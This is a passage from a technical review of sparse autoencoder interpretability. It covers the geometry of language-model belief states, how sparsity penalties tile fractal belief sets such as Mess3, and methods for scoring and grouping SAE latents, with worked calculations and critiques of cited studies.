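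Similar mixing is a risk in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the Levina–Bickel estimator to 50 maths problems, with up to 30 generated tokens per problem. It uses k = 20, and many of a point's 20 nearest neighbours could come from the same solution.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measured the correlation dimension of something closer to a belief, the vector of a model's log probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text. For well-trained models on encyclopedia articles, the dimension settled at about 6.5. It was about 5 for computer code and more than 10 for text with its words shuffled. With more context, the dimension rose from about 3 for very short contexts to 8 at 32 tokens, then fell back to 6.5.

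Next-token probabilities can leave out part of a belief, as they do in RRXOR. Du and Tanaka-Ishii checked for this by joining the vectors from several successive positions, which made little difference. Distances between log probabilities are a more serious concern, because they give a very rare token as much weight as a common one. Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge that errors on rare tokens can therefore change the dimension while hardly affecting the model's loss. The fractional estimate of 6.5 is also not enough to indicate a fractal, since noise or a mixture of different regions can produce fractional estimates too.

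Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, found some direct evidence that token embeddings do not form a smooth surface. They counted how many embeddings lie within each radius of a given token. A manifold looks like flat space of one fixed dimension when seen closely enough, so a log-log plot of this count against the radius should be a straight line. In each of the four models they tested, the slope changed for some tokens by more than chance would explain. In GPT2, Llemma7B and Mistral7B, the slope sometimes increased with the radius, which also rules out a looser model in which the dimension can fall but not rise at larger distances.

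The result undermines assigning one dimension to the whole cloud of embeddings. It doesn't show that the embeddings form a fractal, because sharp points, strong curvature or regions of different dimension would also make them fail the test. Embeddings also carry no information about context, so they are not beliefs.

### Comparing activations with their reconstructions

For a dictionary, it is useful to compare the activations with their reconstructions by computing C(r) for both on the same strings and plotting the two slopes on the same axes. The slopes' absolute values matter less here because the sampling problems affect both curves.

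At very small distances, an SAE's reconstructions can't have a higher true dimension than the activations. While the same latents stay active, the SAE's output is a linear function of its input. There are only finitely many groups of latents, so the limit follows from applying Schulte and Rügamer's argument to each group separately. The reconstructions can have a lower dimension, however. Where only one latent is active, for example, they lie on a line. A proof in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) relies on the fact that reconstructing an r-dimensional manifold with Lipschitz maps takes at least r latent dimensions.

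At measurable distances, several patterns would be informative:

- If both curves share a plateau but only the activations' slope rises below it, the dictionary has probably discarded noise and kept the set's structure down to that scale.
- If the reconstructions' slope drops towards zero while the activations' plateau continues, the dictionary is merging nearby beliefs, and the distance at which the drop begins shows how much detail is lost.
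- If the reconstructions' slope is higher over some range, neighbouring beliefs may be activating different latents, so that their reconstructions jump apart.

Matching curves are much weaker evidence. John Marstrand proved in 1954 that projecting a planar set with a dimension below one onto almost any line leaves its dimension unchanged, and later work extended this to the correlation dimension. Mess3's correlation dimension is below one, so a tiling with one active latent per region could discard one of the belief's two coordinates and still produce the right slope.

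Even perfect reconstruction doesn't determine a unique dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct points on a line with zero error. All of these SAEs would pass a dimension test, even though every active decoder direction in one can be nearly perpendicular to every active decoder direction in another.

Comparing distances pair by pair is a stricter test than comparing two slopes. For pairs of strings whose activations are a distance r apart, one can measure the distance between their reconstructions. A dictionary that flattens the triangle onto a few lines would make some of those reconstructions nearly coincide, even if the overall slope stayed the same.

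## Predicting how a sparsity penalty divides the set

If we know the shape of a belief set, we can predict how a sparsity penalty will divide it before we train an SAE. To do this, we compare the penalties for different codes that represent the same belief. The calculations in this section are not taken from a paper unless the text names one.

### The cost of a single belief

Suppose a network represents the three corners of the belief triangle as unit vectors at right angles, and the SAE's constant vector is zero. With one latent per corner, the activation values for a belief (p, q, r) are p, q and r. These add up to one, so the L1 penalty is the same for every belief. All three latents are active inside the triangle.

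A single latent that points in the direction of the belief vector can reproduce it as well as three latents can. Its activation is the length of that vector, √(p² + q² + r²), which is less than one everywhere except at the corners. For the uniform belief the length is 0.577, so replacing three latents with one cuts the L1 penalty by 42%. For (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), the belief after one token of Mess3, the reduction is only 14%.

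Moving the constant vector to the centre of the triangle changes the size of the sparsity penalty, because the latents then only have to supply the difference from the centre.

| Belief | L1 cost, constant at zero: corner latents | One aimed latent | L1 cost, constant at centre: corner latents | One aimed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.816 | 0.408 |
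| (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) | 1 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.816 | 0.816 |

The uniform belief now incurs no sparsity penalty, and tiling reduces the penalty most at the midpoints of the edges, where the observer considers two states equally likely. In both cases, the penalty favors tiling most strongly where beliefs are mixed and not at all at the corners.

An L0 penalty instead counts active latents. With the constant at zero, the aimed latent reduces the number of active latents from three to one throughout the interior, however close the belief is to a corner. With the constant at the centre, it reduces the number from two to one almost everywhere.

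This matters for Mess3 because its beliefs are mostly near the corners. Averaged over three-token strings weighted by frequency, a perfect one-latent code would reduce the L1 penalty by only about 10% (11% with the constant at the centre). The same code would reduce an L0 penalty by a half to two-thirds. The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE, which counts active latents, should therefore favour tiling Mess3 much more strongly than an L1 penalty does.

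No dictionary can have a latent pointing at every belief, so using a single latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the penalty by more than the error it adds. Take a latent pointing at the centre of the triangle, with the constant at zero, and a belief at distance δ from the centre. Ignoring shrinkage, the latent gives a loss of 0.577λ + δ², where λ is the weight of the penalty, and the corner code gives a loss of λ. The single latent has the lower loss while δ² is below 0.423λ. For λ = 0.1 that allows a tile with a radius of 0.21, in a triangle with sides of 1.41. For λ = 0.01 the radius is 0.065, and covering the triangle would take at least 65 such tiles. A weaker penalty therefore still favours tiling, but with smaller tiles, so the SAE needs more latents before tiling lowers the loss.

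### Where a latent can fire

These penalties assume that the encoder can switch a latent on in one small region and off everywhere else, which it often can't do. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives the region of activation space in which each kind of latent can be active.

A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b is positive, where x is the activation vector, w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix and b is its bias. The points where it fires form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent also fires on a half-space, but its output jumps from zero to its threshold value at the boundary, whereas a ReLU latent's output rises gradually from zero. Two almost identical beliefs on either side of a JumpReLU boundary can therefore get visibly different reconstructions.

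Within the belief plane, the boundary of the region where a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires is a straight line. Any line that cuts a triangle leaves at least one corner on each side, so a latent that fires anywhere in the triangle must also fire at a corner. If the encoder has only the belief plane to work with, these SAEs therefore can't have a low-penalty latent that fires only in a patch around the uniform belief. Real activations carry other information, such as a record of recent tokens, and the encoder could use those extra dimensions to isolate such a patch.

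An experiment by Hindupur and colleagues shows the same limit. They trained SAEs on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced evenly by angle, with alternate clusters three times as far from the origin as their neighbours. No straight line separates an inner cluster from all the others. They measured each latent by its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the cluster it catches. For an outer cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents fired on exactly the points in that cluster and scored 1. For an inner cluster, the best ones scored at most 0.5.

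A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, so the other latents affect the shape of its region. Hindupur and colleagues show that these regions are unions of pyramids, all with their tips at the pre-encoder bias, a vector that the encoder subtracts from its input. If that bias lies in the belief plane, say at the centre of the triangle, and k is 1, the regions are wedges like slices of a pie. Confident and hesitant beliefs in the same direction then fall in the same wedge, but their activation values differ. If the bias lies off the plane, the pyramids cut the triangle into polygons, some of which can lie in the middle without touching a corner. In the experiment, TopK scored about equally on inner and outer clusters, but not especially well on either.

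Whether a TopK SAE has to tile depends on k. In another of Hindupur and colleagues' experiments, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. To avoid tiling, an SAE on the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on five processes at once would need about ten active latents, two for each process. With k = 5, it would have one active latent per process and would have to tile each process separately. With k = 1, it would have to tile their combinations jointly. If 27 tiles were enough for one Mess3 process, three such processes would take 81 latents when tiled separately and 19,683 when tiled jointly.

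### Tiles that look like token strings

In Mess3, the natural tiles correspond to strings of recent tokens. Each string confines the belief to one of the nested triangles computed earlier, so a latent whose tile covers one of these triangles fires after one particular string. There are 243 strings of five tokens, so a dictionary of 256 latents could give each string its own latent. The contexts that activate one of these latents most strongly would all end in the same string, such as ABCAB, and someone inspecting them would label the latent an n-gram feature, meaning a detector for that string.

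Like the earlier weekday labels, 243 accurate labels of this kind wouldn't reveal the underlying shape, or that two very different strings can leave the observer with nearly the same belief.

The reconstruction error would not reveal the problem either. Suppose each tile outputs one fixed vector, the average belief after its string. Three tiles, one for each possible last token, would explain about 80% of the variance in the beliefs. Nine tiles for pairs of tokens would explain at least 92%, and 27 tiles for triples at least 98%, so the fractal's finer structure would account for at most 2% of the variance.

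A dictionary that minimised squared error would use strings of different lengths. *Some recent developments in quantization of fractal measures* (Kesseböhmer and Zhu, 2015) describes a standard way to divide up a fractal efficiently. For squared error, it makes probability times squared diameter roughly equal across the pieces. With area as a stand-in for squared diameter, this product is about 40 times as large for the string ABC as for AAA, because AAA's triangle is tiny, even though AAA is far more common. An efficient dictionary should therefore have short strings where tokens repeat and longer ones where they vary. Finding n-gram latents of mixed lengths in a toy model therefore doesn't show that the network itself counts n-grams.

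Changing the older tokens can distinguish a latent that tracks the belief from one that responds only to a string of recent tokens. After a long run of As followed by BBA, the belief in A is 0.65. After a long run of Bs followed by ABA, it is only 0.56, although two of the last three tokens are As. A latent that switches on when the belief in A passes 0.6 would fire in the first context and not in the second, while a detector for "mostly As in the last three tokens" would do the opposite. Such contexts are rare, so experimenters have to construct them.

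### When tiling crowds out other features

An SAE trained on a language model's activations has many features to represent, so any latents it uses to tile one feature are unavailable for the others. Michaud and colleagues ask how severe this shortage can become.

They start with the circle mentioned earlier, which could absorb dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. If n latent directions are evenly spaced around a unit circle and each point is reconstructed exactly by its two nearest directions, the average L1 norm of the latent activations is tan(π/n) / (π/n). That is 1.273 for 4 latents, 1.055 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and it can't fall below 1. Going from 4 to 8 latents therefore achieves most of the possible reduction.

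Michaud and colleagues then treat training as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. The total loss is then

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and L is the loss that remains. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, and a second one doesn't help. If every feature were like that, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most common features. For a feature that can be tiled, they assume instead that the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β). They also assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α means that rare features are rarer.

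The best allocation gives each new latent to whichever feature benefits most, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, tiling a common feature soon helps less than discovering a new one, and the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, refining a common feature continues to help more than discovering a rare one, so the number of discovered features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as large finds about five times as many features.

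A single tileable feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature could be tiled and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all tiled the most common feature.

In the paper, SAEs could keep using thousands of latents on a hollow sphere, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs learned to span the space with one latent for each direction along each axis, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, since features in real networks fire with different intensities, and call this probably the strongest argument against the problem.

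Distance may matter because each ReLU latent fires on a half-space. For example, a ReLU latent that fires within 20 degrees of its direction at radius 1 has its boundary 0.94 from the centre, so it never fires at radius 0.5 and fires within 62 degrees at radius 2. A single boundary therefore can't cut out a narrow slice at all distances, whereas a TopK region can, because it is a pyramid that widens in proportion to distance. The paper reports this experiment only for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so its reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

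This evidence favours compact capture of belief sets more than the penalty calculations do. Mess3's beliefs lie at many distances from the centre of the triangle, so a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE should have trouble tiling them and may only span the plane. Tiling should be easy for a belief that always has the same width and only moves around a ring of states, because its geometry is closer to the hollow sphere.

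Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs on real networks are in the harmful regime, because nobody knows α or β. They sorted the latents in each of two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B by how often they fire. The frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That inference looks wrong, because the exponent in their model is 1 + α, so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. Their second estimate of α, which they call highly speculative, uses the exponents of language-model scaling laws and gives 0.07 to 0.34.

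They also looked for tiling directly, since latents packed onto one small shape should have nearly parallel decoder directions. They found few nearly parallel pairs in the Gemma SAEs. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbour in each pair never fired. An SAE trained on an image model had many more nearly parallel pairs, though these could be duplicates.

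### How quickly tiling pays off

Quantization theory can supply a value for β. It studies how well N fixed points can stand in for a whole distribution, and it grew out of work on data compression. If tiles of width ε cover a D-dimensional set, it takes about ε^(−D) of them. Turning this around, N tiles have a width of about N^(−1/D), and the mean squared error falls as

N^(−2/D).

So β should be about 2/D. For a solid triangle, doubling the number of tiles halves the error. For a thin fractal with a dimension of 0.6, the same doubling would cut the error to about a tenth.

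For fractals, the right D depends on how often the process visits each part. Graf and Luschgy (1996), in *The quantization dimension of selfsimilar sets*, calculated it for evenly weighted fractals made of smaller copies of themselves. They extended the result to uneven weights, and in *Asymptotics of the Quantization Errors for Self-Similar Probabilities* (2000) they gave a new proof that also establishes the exact rate at which the error falls. If copy i has probability pᵢ and is sᵢ times the size of the whole, then for squared error D is the solution of

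Σ (pᵢsᵢ²)^(D/(D+2)) = 1.

The theorem requires each map to shrink all distances by one fixed factor, and the copies must not overlap except at their edges.

For a Sierpinski triangle with equal probabilities, the formula gives 1.585. If one copy has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, D falls to about 1.30. The box-counting dimension of that set is still 1.585, and its information dimension is 0.92. The quantization dimension lies between the two because a rarely visited region adds little to the error but still needs some latents. *Quantization dimensions of compactly supported probability measures via Rényi dimensions* (Kesseböhmer, Niemann and Zhu, 2022) proves more generally that, for any distribution on a bounded set, the dimension that governs the slowest rate of error decay is at most the box-counting dimension. It also gives a formula for that dimension that needs no assumption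 about self-similarity or overlap.

The information dimension of Mess3, at most about 0.6, is therefore too low to use for D. A rough estimate comes from replacing the copies in the formula with token strings, using area in place of squared size, and finding the exponent at which the sum is the same for strings of two and three tokens. That exponent is about 0.38, which gives a D of about 1.2 and a β of about 1.6. This estimate ignores the overlap between the triangles and that many are long and thin. Mess3 is still easier to tile than a solid triangle, since doubling the tiles cuts the error to about a third instead of a half, but the difference is much smaller than a D of 0.6 would suggest.

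On the allocation model, tiling a feature crowds out rare features when its dimension D is above 2/α. That threshold is about six if α is 0.34 and about 29 if α is 0.07. A single small belief set would have far too low a dimension to keep taking up an SAE's latents without limit. It would get a few dozen tiles, and the returns on further tiles would then drop quickly.

Michaud and colleagues' measurements seem to contradict this. On hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, they found a β of only about 0.05, whereas 2/D would be 0.25 to 0.33. This is probably because they measured the slope of the total loss, which includes the L1 penalty. A point at distance 1 adds about λ to the loss even with a latent pointing exactly at it, and this constant flattens the curve. On the circle, the part of the loss above this minimum falls as 1/n², as 2/D predicts for a one-dimensional set. The minimum doesn't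 affect where the next latent should go, so 2/D is the better exponent to compare with α.

The 2/D rate assumes that each tile outputs one fixed vector. But an SAE latent also has an activation value, which can carry one coordinate. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and its bias at the centre of a solid triangle has to tile only the directions from that point, so D drops from 2 to 1 and the error falls as N^(−2). The rate also assumes that the encoder can assign every point to its best tile, which half-spaces often prevent, and that training finds the best arrangement. It applies to large dictionaries and noiseless data. Once the tiles are smaller than the noise in the activations, additional tiles fit the noise, which usually has a much higher dimension than the belief set.

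Some evidence suggests that dimension affects real SAEs in the predicted direction. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the geometry of a layer's activations helped predict how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, varying dimension and curvature independently. Dimension governed how fast the error fell, and curvature governed how much error remained in the largest dictionaries.

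The Gemma result supports 2/D less strongly than the results on artificial shapes do, because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and two points can't show whether the error follows a power law. Zaher and colleagues also evaluated the rate at 50 active latents, although the theory describes codes with only one, and they estimated dimension with TwoNN, which is unreliable on language model activations.

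## Scoring a trained autoencoder on known shapes

Predictions about tiling are easiest to check on artificial activations, because the experimenter knows which shapes went into them. Bhalla and colleagues built a test from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed each of the 48 resulting shapes in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They centred each shape at zero and rescaled it to the same average size, because an SAE would otherwise use most of its latents on the largest shapes and treat the smallest as noise.

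Each artificial activation is the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. Bhalla and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs on two million of these activations, each with 512 latents and a different value of k from 3 to 25.

This gives the SAEs plenty of room, according to a count that is not in the paper. The span dimensions of the 48 shapes add up to 126, so the shapes could just fit into 128 dimensions without superposition. Each shape surrounds zero, so a dictionary with non-negative activation values needs at least one more latent than the shape's span dimension to capture it. Capturing all 48 shapes compactly would therefore take 174 latents, which leaves 338 that could go to tiling.

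### Restricted R²

The main score, restricted R², measures how well a small group of latents reproduces one shape's part of the sum. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take all the inputs that contain the shape, along with the shape's true contribution m to each.
2. Find the decoder direction that accounts for the most variance in these contributions, subtract what it accounts for, and repeat until there are n directions.
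3. Run the SAE on the full inputs, keep the activation values of the n chosen latents, set all the others to zero, and decode.
4. Compare the result, m̂, with the true contribution:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m̄ is the average contribution. A score near 1 when n equals the span dimension indicates that the SAE captures the shape compactly. Such a score requires both suitable decoder directions and an encoder that uses them, because the activation values come from the trained SAE.

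A perfect dictionary can get a low score. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes. Step 2 picks one direction on each axis. Those two directions span the plane, so adding their opposites would account for no more variance. But each chosen latent is active only where its coordinate is positive, so the restricted reconstruction loses half of the variance and R² is 0.5. With three latents 120 degrees apart, the score at n = 2 is about 0.46. (Neither figure is from the paper.) Restricted R² is therefore better for comparing SAEs than for judging how close any of them comes to perfect capture.

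### From shattering to dilution

The score peaked near k = 4. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes as k increases. At the lowest values, unrelated shapes share latents, and each shape is split across different groups (shattering). At intermediate values, a compact group of latents spans each shape. At high values, many redundant latents fire at every point and dilute the geometry.

To track the change, they also measured each shape's support size, which is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of its points, and the spread of its latents. A latent's spread is the typical distance between the points where it fires, divided by the typical distance between any two points of the shape. The spread is close to 0 for a latent that covers one small patch and close to 1 for a latent that fires all over the shape.

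The 10% threshold makes the support size a poor detector of fine tiling. If 50 latents split a shape equally, each would fire on 2% of it and none would count. Most tiles would also go uncounted in a Mess3 belief set tiled by token strings.

The label "capture regime" also doesn't fit k = 4 well. Every input contains four shapes, so an SAE with four active latents has an average of one per shape. The shapes span an average of 2.6 dimensions each, so reproducing four of them takes 10 or 11 directions. A single active latent can reproduce only points along a ray, which isn't enough for a circle. The SAE scores best at k = 4, but it can't be capturing most of the shapes accurately there. The evidence that results are worse below k = 4 also comes from a single setting, k = 3, which has too few active latents for each shape to have one.

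A second measurement, based on which latents fire together, gave its clearest results at k between about 8 and 16. That range includes the 10 or 11 directions that four shapes need, so it may be a better guide to where compact capture is possible. Either way, the best k depends on the total span dimension of everything present in an activation, which nobody knows for a language model.

### The same tests on Llama

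Bhalla and colleagues next trained five types of SAE (L1, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, using 500 million tokens of text. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries of increasing size. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. The main analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

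The shapes came from prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as 150 sentences about the temperature outside, 99 about someone's age, and about 900 that gave a colour's hexadecimal code. Nobody knows a concept's true contribution to a language model's activations, so the variation across the prompts has to stand in for it.

Averaged over concepts and SAE types, explained variance kept rising as the test allowed more latents, and levelled off only well beyond each set's span dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs on language models are in the dilution regime.

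Some of the excess probably comes from the score. A set that surrounds zero needs more latents than dimensions, and step 2 gives no preference to the missing ones. The average could also obscure a few concepts that some SAEs capture compactly. But the tuning curves support the same conclusion.

A tuning curve, a tool from neuroscience, shows how strongly one unit responds at each position along a shape. A latent that helps span a curve should respond along much of it, while one that tiles the curve should respond on only one stretch. For the years manifold, a helix of 199 dates, the ten strongest latents in each SAE mostly had smooth, overlapping peaks. But most of the SAEs also had latents for the last digit of the year, which fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

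The digit latents don't fit neatly into any of the three regimes. A latent for years ending in 7 fires on about 20 separate short stretches of the helix, so it isn't a local tile. Together with a decade latent, it identifies the exact year. Position is therefore readable without compact capture, but someone searching for tiles with a single peak could easily miss this.

For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues coloured each point in the surrounding space by the latent that fired most strongly there. TopK SAEs divided the space into angular sectors and L1 SAEs divided it along straight lines, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of encoder geometry would suggest. The shape of the regions therefore depends on the type of SAE as well as on the model.

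Different SAEs seem to divide the same set of points in different ways while keeping much the same information about position. When Bhalla and colleagues matched latents between SAEs, the decoder directions agreed only weakly, and activation values on random text agreed little better. But the activation patterns agreed strongly on the points of a single concept.

For the days and the colours, they took the three best latents for each concept and plotted the set in several ways. Projecting the original activations onto the span of the three decoder directions preserved the shape better than decoding the three latents or plotting their activation values. So the three directions spanned roughly the right subspace, and most of the distortion came from the activation values. For a belief set, this would mean that the plane can be recovered from the dictionary even when the beliefs are hard to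 read from the latents.

### Grouping latents by direction

Step 2 of the score finds the relevant latents when the shape is known. An unknown shape requires grouping the latents first, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) does by the cosine between decoder directions.

They expect the sparsity penalty to make a large SAE tile a two-dimensional shape with many latents. Neighbouring latents have decoder directions with high cosine similarity, so linking every pair whose similarity exceeds some threshold joins them all into one cluster. To see what a cluster represents, one sets all other latents to zero, decodes, and plots the result with PCA.

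Engels and colleagues tested the first part of this on a unit circle. With only two latents, an L1 SAE kept both active at every point and used its constant vector to shift the circle into the region those latents could represent. With ten latents, the directions spread around the circle and only some latents were active at a time, which cut the sparsity term from 1.93 to about 1.27. Two training runs arranged the directions differently.

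They then trained an SAE with 64 latents on two circles in perpendicular planes, with only one circle present in each input. Almost every latent that ever fired lay in one of the two planes, and clustering recovered both circles nearly perfectly. This is an easy case, because the circles never appear together and every direction in one plane is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

Language models gave fewer clear results. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by eye. The most interesting clusters formed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and got about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and found the days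 and months again, but nothing else clearly multidimensional. The weekday cluster appeared only at intermediate cosine thresholds, because a low threshold merged everything into one giant cluster and a high one split up the weekdays.

Clustering by cosine finds the shape of a belief set only if the SAE has tiled it. The three directions from the centre of a triangle to its corners have pairwise cosines of −1/2, so any positive threshold separates them. If an SAE captured a belief triangle compactly, this method would put its latents in three different groups.

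The automatic filter that Engels and colleagues apply to the clusters could also reject a belief set. One of its two scores, the mixture index, is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow flat band. A high value suggests that the set mostly has fewer dimensions than it appears to. The index was 0.64 for an artificial set that they count as reducible, 0.18 for one that they count as irreducible, and 0.475 for the weekday circle in GPT-2. For the standard Mess3, it is about 0.54 when calculated from the frequencies of three-token strings. Most Mess3 beliefs lie near the corners of the triangle, so a band along one side contains more than half of them. By this score, Mess3 would look less two-dimensional than the weekdays, although both of its dimensions matter for prediction.

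### Grouping latents by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents should not be clustered by cosine similarity, because latents that belong together may point in different directions. They use firing patterns instead. Counts of how often two latents fire together are misleading, since a latent that fires on nearly every input fires together with every other latent. Two latents can also be correlated only because each is related to a third.

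The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, deals with both problems. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each combination of active and inactive latents a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relationship between latents i and j once the model has accounted for all the others. A positive coupling means that one latent makes the other more likely to fire, and a negative coupling means that it makes the other less likely to fire. If the coupling is zero, the two are independent given the rest.

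With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln(P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only first) × P(only second)))

Suppose two latents each fire on 20% of inputs. If they fire together on 10%, then each fires alone on 10% and neither fires on 70%, so J is about +0.49. If they fire together on only 1%, as neighbouring tiles might, J is about −0.44. No such formula exists for hundreds of latents, so Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings numerically, with a penalty that removes weak ones. They then search for communities of latents with strong couplings of either sign, and check that each community's activity is low-dimensional.

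The signs indicate how an SAE represents a shape. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in a group:

- In compact capture, the group is about as large as the span dimension and the signs are mostly positive, because the same latents fire at every point.
- In shattering, the group is much larger and the signs are mostly negative, because each latent excludes the others.
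- In dilution, the group is also large but the signs are mixed.

Dilution is therefore the hardest case for this method too, because mixed signs don't form clean communities.

To compare ways of grouping latents, they took the three best latents for each of three concepts in Llama (colours, days and temperature) and measured the similarity of every pair in five ways. A good measure should give high values for pairs within a concept and low values for pairs from different concepts.

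| Similarity measure | Did it separate the three concepts? |
|---|---|
| Cosine between decoder directions | No |
| Probability that one latent fires given that the other does | Yes |
| Pearson correlation of activation values | No |
| Pointwise mutual information | The paper gives no verdict |
| Ising coupling | Yes |

The comparison covers only nine latents and is judged by how the similarity matrices look. It doesn't show that Ising couplings are better than the conditional probability, which is much easier to compute. The failure of cosine similarity is consistent with Engels and colleagues finding only a small number of concepts by direction.

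On a larger scale, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias from a BatchTopK SAE without labels. It also found a previously unidentified set of latents that seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Goodfire, where most of the team works, nevertheless doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach and is developing other kinds of dictionary.

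Belief sets are also a problem because their latents can be active too often for the Ising model to group them. If an SAE's constant vector is zero, the three corner latents are active at every token, so they provide no information about couplings. If the constant is at the centre of the triangle, two of the three latents are active for almost every belief. The third is then inactive, which makes the couplings negative even though this is the most compact code possible. Such a group is too small to count as shattering, and its couplings would have to be positive to count as capture. The Ising method should work better for a belief that matters only in some contexts, such as one about the speaker in a dialogue.

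### Five belief sets in one network

None of the shapes so far is a fractal or comes from a network that tracks beliefs. Levinson ran the closest test, training SAEs on a transformer with known fractal beliefs to check a method for searching Gemma 2 9B.

The data had the same design as the five-process experiment by Shai and colleagues, with three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. Levinson's transformer had three layers and 128 dimensions, and read up to 16 tokens. It predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing among 432 tokens. Accuracy was low partly because a correct prediction requires all five sub-tokens to be right.

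Levinson then trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents on each layer, with k from 3 to 25, and grouped their decoder directions by k-subspace clustering. This method resembles k-means, but each cluster has a flat subspace instead of a centre. The algorithm assigns every direction to the nearest subspace, refits the subspaces, and repeats. A separate procedure picks well-spread starting directions, because the result depends on the starting point.

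Unlike clustering by cosine, this method can group the three corner directions of a triangle, since they lie in one plane. It groups tiles in a common plane equally well, so finding a cluster doesn't show whether the SAE has captured the set compactly or tiled it.

The last step fits a simplex to each cluster. Levinson sets all latents outside the cluster to zero, decodes, and passes the resulting vectors to AANet, a neural network for archetypal analysis. Archetypal analysis describes each data point as a weighted average of a few extreme points. These points are the corners of the simplex, and the weights are barycentric coordinates. AANet learns the corners together with a nonlinear map to and from the data, which allows for some curvature. Levinson fits it with two to five corners and chooses the number at which the error stops falling sharply.

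For the Mess3 clusters, that number was consistently three, which is correct. But the test is better at detecting dimension than corners. Two independent weights can locate a point in a disc as well as in a triangle, and AANet's nonlinear maps can bend one shape into the other, so the test should also give three corners for a disc.

To score the result, Levinson used linear regression to predict each process's belief state from each cluster on held-out data. In the best setting, with k = 12, layer 1 and six clusters, each process matched a different cluster and the sixth cluster was noise.

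| Process | R² |
|---|---|
| `mess3` | 0.893 |
| `mess3_1` | 0.719 |
| `mess3_2` | 0.314 |
| `tom_quantum` (Bloch Walk) | 0.551 |
| `tom_quantum_1` (Bloch Walk) | 0.577 |
| Mean | 0.611 |

The clustering used no labels, but the true beliefs determined which cluster went with which process, and the table shows the best of many settings. The choice of k = 12 is still informative, because the five separate belief sets together span ten dimensions.

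Levinson describes the scores as "genuine but partial recovery" and attributes the shortfall to entanglement, meaning that several processes use the same directions. The evidence is a set of PCA plots in which the sub-tokens of two or three processes separate in the same few components. These plots are limited evidence of entanglement, because PCA can return components that mix two processes even when they occupy perpendicular planes, if the planes have similar variance. In the five-process network of Shai and colleagues, where the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, linear regression accurately recovered each belief set from the activations. Without a similar regression on the raw activations of Levinson's network, it is hard to tell how much the network had failed to learn and how much the SAE or the clustering lost.

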